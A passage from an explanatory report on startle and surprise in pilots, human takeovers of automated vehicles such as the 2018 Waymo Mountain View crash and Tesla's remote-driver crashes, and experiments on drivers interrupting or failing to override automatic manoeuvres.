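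Delay also did the most visible harm in an experiment on startle. *A Flight Simulator Study of the Impairment Effects of Startle on Pilots* (Martin, Murray and colleagues, 2016) reports considerable cognitive impairment in about a third of the pilots tested in a Boeing 737 simulator. An earlier paper, *Startle, Freeze and Denial* by Martin, Murray and Bates, describes what the 18 pilots did. They were approaching a runway in cloud that reached 100 feet below their decision altitude, the height at which a pilot who cannot see the runway must abandon the landing. The startling stimulus came 40 feet above that height. Five pilots performed normally, six were slightly delayed, and the other seven either abandoned the approach at once or reacted very late. Three pilots descended to less than 100 feet above the ground, and two landed from badly unstable approaches.

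The immediate go-arounds, which Martin and colleagues count as impulsive, were much less dangerous than the late reactions and probably did little harm. At a typical descent rate of 700 feet a minute, an aircraft loses 40 feet in about three seconds, and the pilots would then have had to go around anyway.

*Startle Effect Management* (2018), a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) and KLM for the European regulator, also found hasty action. Before any training, 19 pilots flew an automatic approach in which the main screens of the pilot flying went blank. Seventeen stayed calm, but the other two immediately began a go-around without trying to gather information. Both later confirmed that the failure had surprised them. The study did not test whether continuing the approach would have been safer, so these go-arounds were not necessarily overcorrections.

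Measuring overcorrection directly would require more scenarios in which the best response is to do little or nothing. A stall calls for a prompt push on the controls, so pilots score well by acting quickly. A stall test cannot detect the mistake of interrupting a correct automated action.

### Callouts that start with flying the aircraft

Some researchers have tried giving pilots a short routine to follow after a shock. Gillen tested one with 40 two-pilot crews from a US airline in *A Study Evaluating if Targeted Training for Startle Effect Can Improve Pilot Reactions* (2016). Every second crew received a briefing and simulator practice. According to *Training for Startle* (Jackman, 2017), the practice took an hour and taught the crews to call out a fixed sequence: pitch to the horizon, power to 80 percent, wings level, then analyse the problem. The sequence gives startled pilots safe actions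 to take before they understand the fault, much like the fixed pitch and thrust settings in Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed.

Half of the crews flew a high-altitude scenario resembling the start of Air France 447, in which ice blocked the speed probes and the automatic flight systems failed. The other crews were short of fuel and had to abandon a landing because of a landing gear warning. Evaluators graded each crew from 1 to 5, where 1 meant losing the aircraft and 3 meant meeting the US standard for airline pilots.

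| Scenario | Trained crews | Untrained crews |
|---|---|---|
| High altitude, blocked speed probes | 3.72 (11 crews) | 2.67 (9 crews) |
| Low altitude, little fuel | 3.70 (10 crews) | 2.60 (10 crews) |

The gap of about one grade is large, roughly one and a half standard deviations. But it measures the effect of the training, not of surprise, because no crew was warned before flying the scenarios. Every crew eventually recovered, including the nine untrained ones that lost their airspeed readings. Gillen notes that the crews were volunteers who had just finished their regular refresher training, so they may have performed better than usual. The crews trained for the experiment had also practised one high-altitude and one low-altitude emergency, although not the ones in the test.

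### Routines that start with a pause

NLR and KLM did the opposite and taught pilots to calm down first. They borrowed the words "unload, roll, power" from KLM's drill for recovering an aircraft from an unusual attitude and applied them to what they called a "mental upset".

- **Unload:** push back into the seat, breathe slowly, tense and relax the muscles, and ask the other pilot how they are.
- **Roll:** say aloud what you see, hear, feel and smell, without interpreting it yet.
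- **Power:** look for missing or conflicting information, check your assumptions, and think ahead before deciding.

Pilots were to use the routine only when they had time. If the aircraft was out of control or their own safety was at immediate risk, they had to deal with that first.

Forty-four pilots took part in the trial, which combined classroom and simulator training. Among the 19 pilots instructors had assessed beforehand, the share who called out observations before interpreting them rose from 42 to 84 percent. This was the only statistically significant improvement. The number who stayed calm fell from 17 to 15.

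Calling out observations is part of the routine, so these figures mainly show that pilots can learn it. The study had no untrained comparison group and used a different emergency for each test, so practice or an easier scenario could explain some of the gain.

Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020) ran a stronger test of a similar idea in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*. They taught 12 airline pilots a routine called COOL: calm down, observe, outline the problem, and lead by choosing and carrying out a plan. Another 12 flew the same practice flights without the routine. All 24 then flew a small twin-engine aircraft alone in the simulator and faced four emergencies. On one flight, a wing flap stuck and rolled the aircraft. On another, loose cargo slid backwards just after take-off and forced the nose up. The other two emergencies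 were a false stall alarm and a faulty airspeed reading.

| Response | Taught COOL | Not taught COOL |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the bank angle within 40° after the flap fault | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Kept the nose below 20° after the cargo moved | 2 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| If not, brought it back below 20° within ten seconds of the shift | 4 of 10 | 6 of 8 |
| Avoided extending the faulty flaps further | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
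| Flew higher than instructed, for safety, after the cargo moved | 5 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Allowed a longer final approach after the airspeed fault | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

The pilots taught COOL made better decisions but flew worse in the first moments. On average, they met 60 percent of the decision criteria, compared with 34 percent for the others. For the urgent flying tasks, they averaged 55 percent and the others 78 percent. The two groups were equally good at identifying the fault.

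Recordings from the cargo scenario help explain COOL's drawback. Ten COOL pilots let the nose rise too far. The researchers had usable recordings of eight of them, and five of those eight had started their observations before getting the nose back down. One took a deep breath and then described the pitch rising past 30° with a stall warning sounding. The experimenters had told the pilots that urgent flying always came before COOL, and all of them had agreed.

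The results of the flap scenario are harder to explain. Four COOL pilots banked too far, but only two of them had usable recordings, and neither of those two had begun the observations early. The researchers also suspect that pilots who had just learned the routine were unusually keen to use it. They suggest adding "Fly" as a first step, which is how Gillen's callouts begin. Neither study compared the two kinds of routine directly.

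### Unpredictable and varied training

Another remedy is to surprise pilots during training. *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method* (Vlaskamp et al., 2024) notes that instructors usually explain exercises for recovering from unusual attitudes in advance. Pilots then learn the manoeuvre but get no practice in recognising when they need it. In a 2017 experiment by Landman and colleagues, an unexpected stall disrupted steps the pilots had only just practised, and the researchers recommended varying the type and timing of events in training.

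The evidence for varied training is promising but narrow. *Startle and Surprise Intervention Training*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, summarises earlier research there in which varied training helped crews with surprising tasks related to what they had practised. It was still unclear how best to train for completely unrelated surprises. General routines such as COOL are partly meant for such surprises, because pilots can use them on a fault they have not seen before.

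### How startle and surprise affect mental performance

More recent research has tried to separate startle from surprise. Chen and colleagues found that startle, but not surprise, was linked to slower answers on a side task. The effect was small, with answers about 49 milliseconds slower for each extra point on a five-point startle scale. An engine failure slowed answers by about 257 milliseconds compared with a normal take-off, even after the researchers adjusted for how startled and surprised the pilots were.

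A lightning strike was the most startling of the eight events, but on average it slowed the pilots no more than a normal take-off did. It required no action. The engine failure, stuck flap and moving cargo slowed the pilots most, and for longer, and all three required them to correct the aircraft by hand. Responding to a shock may therefore use more mental capacity than the shock itself, although the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of manual flying from other differences between the events.

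Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 simulated flight experiment by Duchevet and colleagues that also found an effect of startle and no separate effect of surprise. But Schwartz and colleagues (2025) gave people a single mental task in a laboratory and found that startle did not hurt their performance, and improved it slightly when the task was demanding. Chen and colleagues suggest that people can compensate for a startle when they face no threat and have nothing else to do.

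The lack of a link with surprise does not contradict the 2017 stall experiment, in which Landman and colleagues changed what pilots expected and scored how they flew. Chen and colleagues instead compared pilots' own ratings of surprise with how fast they sorted numbers. In their study, the more surprising events did tend to slow pilots more, but there were only eight events, so that pattern could have other causes.

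### From the simulator to real flights

Pilots in a simulator know that they are safe, and they expect something to go wrong. NLR considers it almost impossible to reproduce the startle and surprise of a real emergency under these conditions, so the experiments may understate the effect of real danger. Landman and colleagues described the elaborate deception they used to surprise pilots in 2017 as somewhat unrealistic, and the effect they measured may differ in size from the effect in everyday flying. Most of the experiments tested fewer than 30 pilots. Gillen's was larger, but each of its four groups had only 9 to 11 crews.

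There is even less evidence that the training helps in real emergencies. Immediately after the KLM trial, 28 of the 44 pilots said they would use the routine. Two months later, 18 answered a questionnaire. Half of them had been startled or surprised since the trial, but only one had used the routine to control their emotions during such an event. Seven had used it in other circumstances and found it calming.

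Vlaskamp and colleagues interviewed ten pilots from an airline that had taught an adapted version of the routine since 2017. All ten liked it and none reported harm, but they often left out steps, and several described an urge to act at once. The more stressed a pilot is, the more they need the routine and the harder it is to start, which the researchers call the "startle paradox". It may help for pilots to check on each other, because a colleague can notice stress that a startled pilot misses.

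The pilots saw little use for the routine in automation surprises. One estimated that in 90 percent of these cases, pilots are fully aware of the situation and merely expected the machine to do something else. If so, a pilot surprised by automation may need to know what the machine will do next more than they need help calming down.

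## A Waymo test driver and Tesla's remote drivers: crashes after a human took control

A driver supervising an automated car may have only a second or two to work out what it will do next. On 19 October 2018, a test driver in Mountain View, California, reacted to sudden danger by taking control of a Waymo car that was driving itself. He or she steered towards the next lane and collided with a motorcycle. Between July 2025 and August 2026, remote drivers crashed five Tesla robotaxis, but none of these drivers was reacting to sudden danger.

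### The collision in Mountain View

Waymo wrote both public accounts of its crash. One is the narrative in the California DMV's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle*, a form that Waymo signed on 1 November 2018. The other is *The very human challenge of safe driving*, a blog post by Waymo's chief executive.

At 7:16 on a clear morning, the Waymo car, a Chrysler Pacifica minivan, was travelling at about 21 mph in the second lane from the left. A box truck was blocking two lanes, and a passenger car on the left began to move into the Waymo car's lane to get around it. The test driver switched to manual control and started to change into the lane on the right. A motorcyclist riding behind at about 28 mph had just entered that lane to overtake. The motorcycle collided with the Waymo car's right rear corner, and the rider went to hospital.

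According to the state form, the test driver took control "out of an abundance of caution". In the blog post's more urgent account, the other car moved abruptly and the driver reacted quickly to avoid what he thought would be a collision, but did not see the motorcycle.

The trigger was therefore another driver's movement. Neither account mentions any unexpected action by the automation, so this was not automation surprise, though the test driver may well have been surprised. The case is still relevant because he took over from a system that, according to Waymo, was already tracking the merging car and the motorcycle and had correctly predicted what each would do.

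### How a replay simulation works

Waymo simulated the event with its self-driving system in control instead of the human, and says the system would have slowed down, moved slightly within its own lane and avoided a collision.

Engineers use the car's sensor recordings to reconstruct where every road user was at each moment. They place a virtual copy of the car in the scene just before the takeover and let the driving software continue. The software sets the steering and braking, and a model of the vehicle calculates where the car would be a fraction of a second later. This repeats until the danger has passed, and the engineers check whether the virtual car touched anything.

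The other road users are harder to simulate. The simplest method is to replay their recorded movements, which works well while the virtual car stays close to the real car's path. Once it departs from that path, the others are still reacting to where the real car was. In Mountain View, the merging driver may have kept going because the Waymo car was moving out of the way. If so, a replay would move the merging car into the lane even if a real driver would have backed off, and so overstate the danger.

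The motorcyclist might also have behaved differently. Suppose the motorcycle was 10 metres behind the car and still in the same lane. It was gaining by 7 mph, or about 3.1 metres a second, so at steady speeds it would have reached the bumper in 3.2 seconds. If the virtual car had braked gently, slowing by 2 metres a second every second, the rider would have had only 2.0 seconds to change lanes or slow down. The simulated motorcycle follows its recorded path, so it can't respond to the brake lights as a real rider probably would.

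Engineers can instead use a behavioural model to make the other road users brake or steer in response to the virtual car. The result then depends on the model's assumptions about how attentive those road users are and how quickly they react.

Waymo published only its conclusion, so outsiders don't know which method it used, which version of the software it tested, how close the virtual car came to the other vehicles, or whether the result held when the engineers shifted the timing slightly. The French investigators of Air France 447, by contrast, published the method and limits of their simulation. Waymo also had a commercial interest in the answer. It made a similar argument after one of its cars hit a child in January 2026. According to Electrek, the company said its models showed that a human driver would probably have hit the child at twice the speed.

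Part of Waymo's conclusion about Mountain View does not depend on the simulation, however. The motorcycle was already in the right-hand lane, and the collision happened because the Waymo car moved towards it. If the car had stayed in its own lane, it would very probably have missed the motorcycle. The simulation is needed mainly to judge whether the Waymo car would also have avoided the merging car. Even if it had not, two cars scraping each other at around 20 mph would probably have done less harm than a car hitting a motorcyclist.

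The swerve was therefore probably an overcorrection, even if the software is not as good as Waymo says, because the test driver could have braked within the lane himself. But this judgement depends on knowing about the motorcycle. To a driver who had not seen it, the lane on the right would have looked like a sensible escape route.

### Tesla's remote drivers

Most self-driving companies let their remote staff advise vehicles that get stuck, but not drive them. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that its remote specialists can only make suggestions, which a truck follows if it can do so safely.

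Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. In its reply to Markey on 26 March 2026, the company said that remote operators can take direct control only at 2 mph or less and can then drive at up to 10 mph. It said this lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for emergency services or a Tesla employee to reach it.

US companies must report robotaxi crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Tesla kept its crash descriptions confidential until May 2026. After Tesla released them, *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (O'Kane, 2026) reported that remote operators had been driving in two of the 17 crashes. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes a third case, and *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows* (Lambert, 2026)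 describes two more from August.

| Date and place | Situation | Remote driver's action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The car had stopped at the side of a street and would not move forward. | Gradually sped up, turned left and mounted the kerb. | Hit a metal fence at 8 mph. One minor injury. |
| January 2026, Austin | The car had stopped, and the safety monitor on board had asked for help with navigation. | Drove straight ahead. | Hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. |
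| May 2026, Houston | The car had stopped on a dead-end road and needed help getting out. | Kept trying to recover the car after it entered a grassy slope. | Hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. |
| August 2026, Dallas | The car had stopped between a concrete mixer truck and a parked SUV. | Moved forward. | Touched the SUV at 0.4 mph. |
| August 2026, Austin | The car was in an alley between a utility pole and a dumpster. Tesla gave no reason for the remote driving. | Drove straight ahead. | Hit the dumpster at about 1 mph. |

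The total number of remote-driver crashes was still five in late November, when *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counted 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes through September. Motorhead's newsletter is critical of Tesla, but its remote-driver count matches Lambert's.

The remote drivers were responding to requests for help. In at least four of the five cases, the car had stopped or could not continue, so the driver had time to look around before moving. The crashes are therefore poor evidence about the effects of surprise. They suggest a different weakness, that a human may take over with only a partial view of the surroundings.

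A remote driver sees the street through cameras and cannot feel the car tilt or brush against something. Touching an SUV at 0.4 mph looks more like a misjudged gap than careless speed. In the first two Austin crashes, a safety monitor in the car had a more direct view than the person steering. A partial view is a plausible but unconfirmed cause of the crashes, because Tesla's narratives don't include what the remote drivers could see. A driver sitting in the Houston car might also have missed a hidden stump.

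Transmission delay may also have contributed. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 1.2 metres at 9 mph but only 5 centimetres at 0.4 mph. Delay could therefore have contributed to the barricade crash but is less likely to explain the one in Dallas. Tesla gave Markey no figures for its own delay.

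### What would have happened without a remote driver

If nobody had taken over, the stopped cars would probably have stayed where they were and avoided these collisions. But a stuck car can block traffic or strand a passenger, and someone may still drive into it. In six of the 17 crashes summarised in Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, another road user ran into a stationary robotaxi. Those cars were waiting at traffic lights or junctions, so the figure doesn't measure the risk to a stuck car.

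Advice from remote staff is an intermediate option. In its reply to Markey, Waymo said its remote staff answer queries from the car and suggest paths, which the car can reject. The car keeps using its own sensors while it acts on the advice. Waymo also has one tool for prompting a stopped car to move off a fast road, at 2 mph and with fixed steering angles, but said it had never used the tool outside training.

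According to Markey's office, the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. The car's software could have rejected the operator's advice.

### What a fair comparison would need

Lambert points out that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, which is bound to be true because a takeover that goes well doesn't produce a crash report. Electrek acknowledges that nobody can calculate a crash rate without knowing how often remote operators intervene. Markey asked seven companies for that number, and all seven refused.

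Even a crash rate would not settle whether remote driving is a good idea, because remote drivers take over cars that the software could not move, often in tight spaces. The software also hits things in such places. In January 2026, a Tesla robotaxi driving itself came to a blocked alley and reversed into an electricity pole, and another clipped a parked tow truck on a narrow street.

A fair comparison would therefore take cars stuck in similar situations and compare remote driving with remote advice, sending an employee, and waiting. It would count delays and blocked roads as well as collisions. Ideally, the company would choose at random among the options that seemed safe in each case. Tesla says it logs all remote actions, so it should already have much of the data for a less rigorous comparison.

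Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, don't use remote driving, so comparing their crash reports with Tesla's would be misleading. Motorhead found no remote driver in the more than 2,700 reports the two companies have filed since 2021, but that reflects their rules, not the skill of their remote staff.

The reports would also have to record consistently who was driving. On the form for the Mountain View crash, Waymo ticked "conventional mode", which means a human was in control. Motorhead notes that Tesla reported all five remote-driver crashes with its automated system "verified engaged", and that for two of them it did not mark a remote operator in the driver field. Someone who classified the crashes only by driving mode would attribute the Waymo crash to a human and the Tesla crashes to software.

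Crash statistics can also miss takeovers because of their time limits. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey has questioned Tesla's use of a five-second window in the safety statistics for its consumer driving software, when the federal reporting window is 30 seconds. If a driver switches off the software, overcorrects and crashes ten seconds after switching it off, the crash falls within the federal window but outside Tesla's. Late reporting is another problem. NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that the agency was investigating numerous crashes that the company had reported several months or more after they happened.

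A company could replay every takeover by test drivers like the one in Mountain View over a given period, instead of only those that ended in a crash. In some replays, the software would probably hit something that the human avoided. Test drivers are there to prevent such crashes, and the company would need to weigh these cases against the crashes that test drivers cause. Replays would still depend on assumptions about other road users. In experiments, researchers can give many drivers the same automatic manoeuvre and record what happens when they interrupt it.

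## Experiments on drivers who interrupt an automatic manoeuvre

In these experiments, a car that is driving itself meets a sudden hazard and correctly brakes or swerves. The researchers record whether the driver intervenes, how the driver uses the pedals and steering wheel, and whether the car then leaves its lane or hits something. Because the researchers designed the manoeuvre, they know it would have avoided a collision without the driver's intervention.

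Most of the studies concern conditional automation, in which drivers may look away from the road until the car signals them to take over. Under partial automation, which is what most drivers have today, they must watch the road constantly. In both cases, the driver can take over at any moment.

### Takeovers on instruction

In *What happens when drivers of automated vehicles take over control in critical brake situations?* (2020), Roche, Thüring and Trukenbrod put 42 attentive drivers in a simulator and had the vehicle ahead brake sharply nine times. They varied the time gap to that vehicle and how hard the automation braked. The drivers took over very quickly and responded more strongly when the danger was greater. But they braked much harder than the automation and changed lanes unnecessarily.

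Braking too hard reduces the risk of hitting something ahead but increases the risk of being hit from behind. A car at speed v that slows at a constant rate a stops within v²/(2a). At 30 m/s (67 mph), that is 90 metres if the car slows at 5 m/s² and 56 metres at 8 m/s², so the harder braking leaves the vehicle behind 34 metres less in which to stop. An unnecessary lane change risks a collision with a vehicle that is overtaking, as the motorcycle was in Mountain View.

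Roche, Becker and Thüring (2022), in *What happens when drivers of automated vehicles take over control*, put sixty drivers through eight double lane changes each, in which the car moves out around an obstacle and back. A sound signalled when to take over, which let the researchers control how close the obstacle was and how much of the tyres' grip the car was using at that point. The drivers again responded fast, but they braked and steered more than necessary, which made lane departures and collisions more likely. Britten and colleagues (2023), in *Do you trust me?*, summarise the result more bluntly, saying that drivers who took over tended to leave the lane or hit the obstacle.

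The physics of tyres offers a plausible explanation. Braking and cornering draw on the same grip, so the two forces together cannot exceed a limit:

√(braking² + cornering²) ≤ available grip

Suppose the road allows 0.9 g and the swerve needs 0.6 g of cornering. The car can then brake at up to √(0.81 − 0.36), or about 0.67 g, and still follow its path. If the driver brakes at 0.8 g, only about 0.41 g is left for cornering, and the car runs wide.

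Surprise alone can't explain these responses, because the drivers faced eight or nine emergencies in one session and must have expected the later ones. Neither experiment shows how often drivers would have intervened by choice, because the researchers required every takeover.

### Takeovers by choice

In two simulator studies with a total of 100 people, Becker, Brandenburg and Thüring (2022) let drivers decide whether to take over when the automation braked hard (*Driver-initiated take-overs during critical braking maneuvers in automated driving*). According to Britten and colleagues, the automation was responding to a vehicle cutting in, drivers intervened between 15.7 and 25.5 percent of the time, and some of these interventions led to collisions.

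Drivers were more likely to take over when the time gap was short and when they had little trust in the automation. To influence trust, the researchers first had drivers experience automation of differing reliability. The amount of grip the manoeuvre used affected the decision only in combination with time gap and trust, but rear-end collisions were more common when it used more. When a car is braking near the limit of its grip, the driver has little room for error, so an intervention that would be harmless in gentle braking may cause a crash.

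Britten and colleagues found far fewer interventions on a test track in Virginia. They told 36 people, aged 30 to 75, that the car could drive itself, but an experimenter in the back seat secretly drove it. The participants first spent about two hours on public roads, switching between manual driving and two levels of automation. On the track, their car followed another vehicle at about 45 mph towards a cardboard box in the lane. For half of the participants, the car braked to a stop before the box while the vehicle ahead swerved, and for the others the car swerved while the vehicle ahead braked.

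Only 2 of the 34 participants with usable video intervened, one in each group, although 11 reached for the steering wheel or pedals. Both interventions were safe. The driver whose car was swerving pressed the brake but let the car finish changing lanes. The driver whose car was braking steered around the box into the next lane and stopped there. The car would have stopped by itself about 9 metres before the box, so this driver made the same kind of unnecessary lane change as people in the 2020 simulator study. The lane change wasn't an overcorrection, because it did no harm on an empty track.

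### Why so few intervened on the track

The manoeuvres in Virginia were much milder, at about 0.3 g. Britten and colleagues put the average time gap to the box at 1.5 seconds, though the distances they report imply nearly 4 seconds. Either figure is far longer than the 0.05 to 0.31 seconds they give for Becker's experiments. Becker and colleagues found that short gaps prompt interventions, so the longer gaps in Virginia probably explain much of the contrast.

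The participants had also experienced two hours of trouble-free driving and had heard that they did not need to watch the road. They knew that someone in the back had a second set of controls for emergencies, so some may have left the problem to that person instead of trusting the car. Britten and colleagues did not measure trust with a questionnaire.

It is less clear how driving a real car changes drivers' behaviour. Drivers might be more willing to experiment in a simulator, or slower to react, because they are safe. Britten and colleagues cite an experiment by Eriksson in which people responded to takeover requests faster in real traffic than in a simulator. Simulator results also vary widely. In a simulator experiment by Karakaya and Bengler, more than half of the drivers intervened while the car was bringing itself to a safe state.

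The track result is also imprecise. With 2 interventions among 34 people, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 to 20 percent, which overlaps with Becker's range. The two safe interventions are even weaker evidence about safety, because if half of all such interventions ended badly, two in a row would still go well a quarter of the time. This evidence only weakly supports Britten and colleagues' conclusion that drivers do not overcorrect in reaction to sudden automatic manoeuvres, and it does so only for gentle ones.

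### Steering once control returns

A driver who takes over may have to steer at once. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, studied faults that come without warning. In their simulator, the automation drove round a bend and then began to turn slightly too much or too little, so that the car drifted towards the edge of the road. The researchers varied the severity of the fault, which they measured as the time T, in seconds, before the car would leave the road if nobody steered. The average driver took over with this much time left:

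0.33 + 0.36·T

Drivers took over after about 2.9 seconds when T = 5, leaving 2.1 seconds, and after about 1.6 seconds when T = 3, leaving 1.4 seconds. They reacted faster to the more severe fault but still had less time left.

Drivers turned the wheel further when they had less time left. The largest turn was roughly proportional to the remaining time raised to the power −0.85, so halving the time increased the steering by about 80 percent. This steering mostly suited the situation, though it may look like an overcorrection, and the car left the road in only 0.25 percent of trials. A distracting listening task delayed takeovers by about 0.1 seconds and reduced steering by about 12 percent for the same remaining time.

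Every trial contained a fault, so these drivers were more prepared than most people on a real road would be. Mole and colleagues also found that a driver's timing varied more from trial to trial than average timing varied between drivers. A driver who has coped well once may therefore respond late the next time. The researchers' model predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in simulations of plausible faults on real roads.

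A driver who reacts at the right time can still steer too much or too little if the car handles differently from when they last steered. A Stanford University news release, *Taking back control of an autonomous car affects human steering behavior* (2016), describes an experiment by Holly Russell and colleagues with 22 drivers on a test track. Each drove a 15-second course with a lane change and then let the car drive back to the start. After four rounds, the researchers changed the steering ratio from 15:1 to 2:1 to imitate the more sensitive steering that drivers feel at higher speed. The same movement of the steering wheel then turned the front wheels 7.5 times as far.

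The drivers knew about the change and could try it out on the straight, but they still wobbled as they corrected for steering too much or too little. When the researchers restored the original ratio ten rounds later, the drivers turned the wheel too little. The researchers explain that a person can know about a change while their trained movements still fit the old car, and that only practice adjusts them.

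The new ratio multiplies the gain in the equation for delayed corrections given at the start. A driver who had been correcting a quarter of the error at each step would now correct by 1.9 times the error, and the swings would grow. The drivers in the experiment adapted well enough to avoid this, and none missed the lane change. The test was harsh because sideways acceleration for a given turn of the wheel rises roughly with the square of the speed, so a real car would have to go nearly three times as fast for its steering to become 7.5 times as sensitive.

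### False emergency braking

In the cases so far, the best response to sudden braking has been not to intervene. But automatic emergency braking sometimes reacts to an obstacle that isn't in the way, and the driver then needs to override it. Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, tested 32 people in a simulator in Ingolstadt, Germany. The vehicle ahead moved into a left-turn lane, and the participant's car wrongly treated it as an obstacle. The car sounded a warning, displayed a collision message and braked hard with a truck behind it. The driver could cancel the braking only by pressing the accelerator.

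| Response before the car stopped | Drivers |
|---|---|
| Pressed the accelerator | 7 |
| Put a foot on the accelerator but did not press it | 9 |
| Pressed the brake | 7 |
| Did not move their foot | 9 |

The seven drivers who braked did the opposite of what was needed. Paula and colleagues do not report how many cars the truck hit, so it is unclear how often the extra braking made the outcome worse. Another 18 pressed neither pedal before the car stopped, although 30 of the 32 participants later said they had recognised the need to intervene. Even the seven successful drivers took an average of 0.8 seconds to move their foot and another 1.1 seconds to press the pedal. In that time, a car braking at the lowest rate the researchers programmed would slow from 100 to about 66 km/h.

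There was no sign that written instructions helped. Half of the participants had read a sheet, modelled on Volkswagen and Tesla manuals, that explained how to override the system. Two of these 16 pressed the accelerator, compared with five of the 16 who had not read it, a difference too small to show that the sheet did harm. The researchers suggest that people fall back on practised reactions in an emergency, and few drivers have practised accelerating when a collision warning sounds.

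The hesitation was also reasonable. False and correct emergency braking begin the same way, and a driver who accelerates during correct braking may cause the crash the system was about to prevent. To choose well, the driver has to check the road ahead and the mirror within a second or two.

### Drivers who do not intervene

Drivers can also make the opposite mistake and fail to intervene when the automation is about to cause a crash. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three experiments on a Swedish test track with 106 drivers, who supervised a car that drove almost perfectly for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle ahead pulled out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation neither braked nor steered to avoid. Of the 76 drivers in the relevant groups, 21 (28 percent) crashed while looking straight at the object,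 even though the researchers had explained the system's limits and reminded them to pay attention.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analysed the same 76 drivers in more detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. A third of those who crashed never touched the steering wheel, and about half never steered. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not help, as 9 of the 30 under that requirement crashed, compared with 12 of the other 46. Trust mattered much more. All 21 crashes occurred among the 46 drivers who reported high trust that the car would handle the obstacle, and none among the 26 who reported low trust. The drivers gave these ratings after the event, so the crash may have influenced some answers.

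The crashes in Sweden and the drivers' calm in Virginia may have the same cause. In both places, people who had watched a car drive well expected it to deal with an obstacle, and in Virginia they were right. Building trust to discourage unnecessary interventions could therefore lead to more crashes like those in Sweden, while teaching drivers to distrust the car could lead to more interventions like those in Becker's simulator. The comparison isn't exact, because the Swedish drivers were responsible for supervising the car and the Virginia drivers were not.

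A clear request to take over largely avoids this dilemma. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving*, repeated the Swedish obstacle test with 33 drivers who received a request either 9 or 18 seconds before they would reach the obstacle. Another 15 drove with adaptive cruise control, which regulates speed but leaves the steering to the driver. Nobody crashed, and the drivers who received the early request began braking sooner, some before the obstacle came into view. This works only if the car detects that it needs help, which it did not do in Victor's scenario.

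*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a more recent simulator study, also found that people reacted to hazards later, and with less time to spare, when they supervised partial automation than when they drove themselves. *Highly automated driving*, a study of requested takeovers, found a higher risk of collision among people with greater inhibitory control, the ability to suppress an automatic response. That ability might help someone who overreacts to a correct manoeuvre, but a driver heading for an obstacle has to act quickly.

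### How often each error occurs

The experiments give the chance of an error once a particular situation has arisen. How often the error happens also depends on how often that situation arises, and therefore on how reliable the automation is. When the automation handled the emergency correctly, between 5.9 percent (in Virginia) and 25.5 percent (Becker's highest rate) of drivers intervened anyway. When it didn't, 28 percent (in Sweden) failed to intervene and crashed.

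| Emergencies the automation handles correctly | Unneeded interventions | Crashes from failing to intervene | Share of unneeded interventions that would have to end in a crash to cause as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 of 1,000 | 58–252 | 3 | 1–5% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 53–230 | 28 | 12–52% |

Unneeded interventions are more common in both rows of the table, but most may be harmless, whereas every failure to intervene in this calculation ends in a crash. With very reliable automation, unneeded interventions would cause more crashes even if only a few percent of them went wrong. With less reliable automation, failing to intervene could easily be the bigger problem. We can't tell from the experiments which applies, because none of them measured precisely how often a voluntary intervention turns a safe manoeuvre into a crash. The rates also come from different vehicles, hazards and instructions,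 so the table shows how the balance shifts with reliability but is not a forecast.

In real traffic, drivers also intervene for reasons that have little to do with emergencies. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), by researchers at Porsche, cites recordings of everyday driving in which drivers initiated most takeovers to adjust the driving to their wishes. Other takeovers are unintentional. One Tesla user interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* explained that if the car jerks the steering wheel while the driver is holding it, the driver's grip automatically switches the system off.

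Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using partial automation on real roads. In 2,031 of those they analysed, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 percent of these cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before.

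That does not mean that the drivers made matters worse. If s is the gap, c the closing speed and b how much harder the car is braking than the vehicle ahead, the time to collision changes at the rate

−1 + s·b/c²

The time to collision keeps falling until the braking rate b exceeds c²/s, where c is the closing speed and s is the gap, but steady braking above half that value is enough to avoid a collision. With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the time to collision falls at first unless b is above 3.3 metres per second squared. Yet a driver who brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared stops closing in after four seconds, with 10 metres to spare.

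The drivers' hardest braking was generally stronger than the minimum that Wang and Zhou calculated. But that minimum assumes that the driver reacts instantly and the vehicle ahead keeps its speed, so a careful driver would exceed it too. Some of the takeovers were probably necessary. Wang and Zhou classed 323 of the 749 safety-critical cases they reviewed as rapid closing on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, the recorded sensor data omitted that vehicle, showed it late or disagreed with the video.

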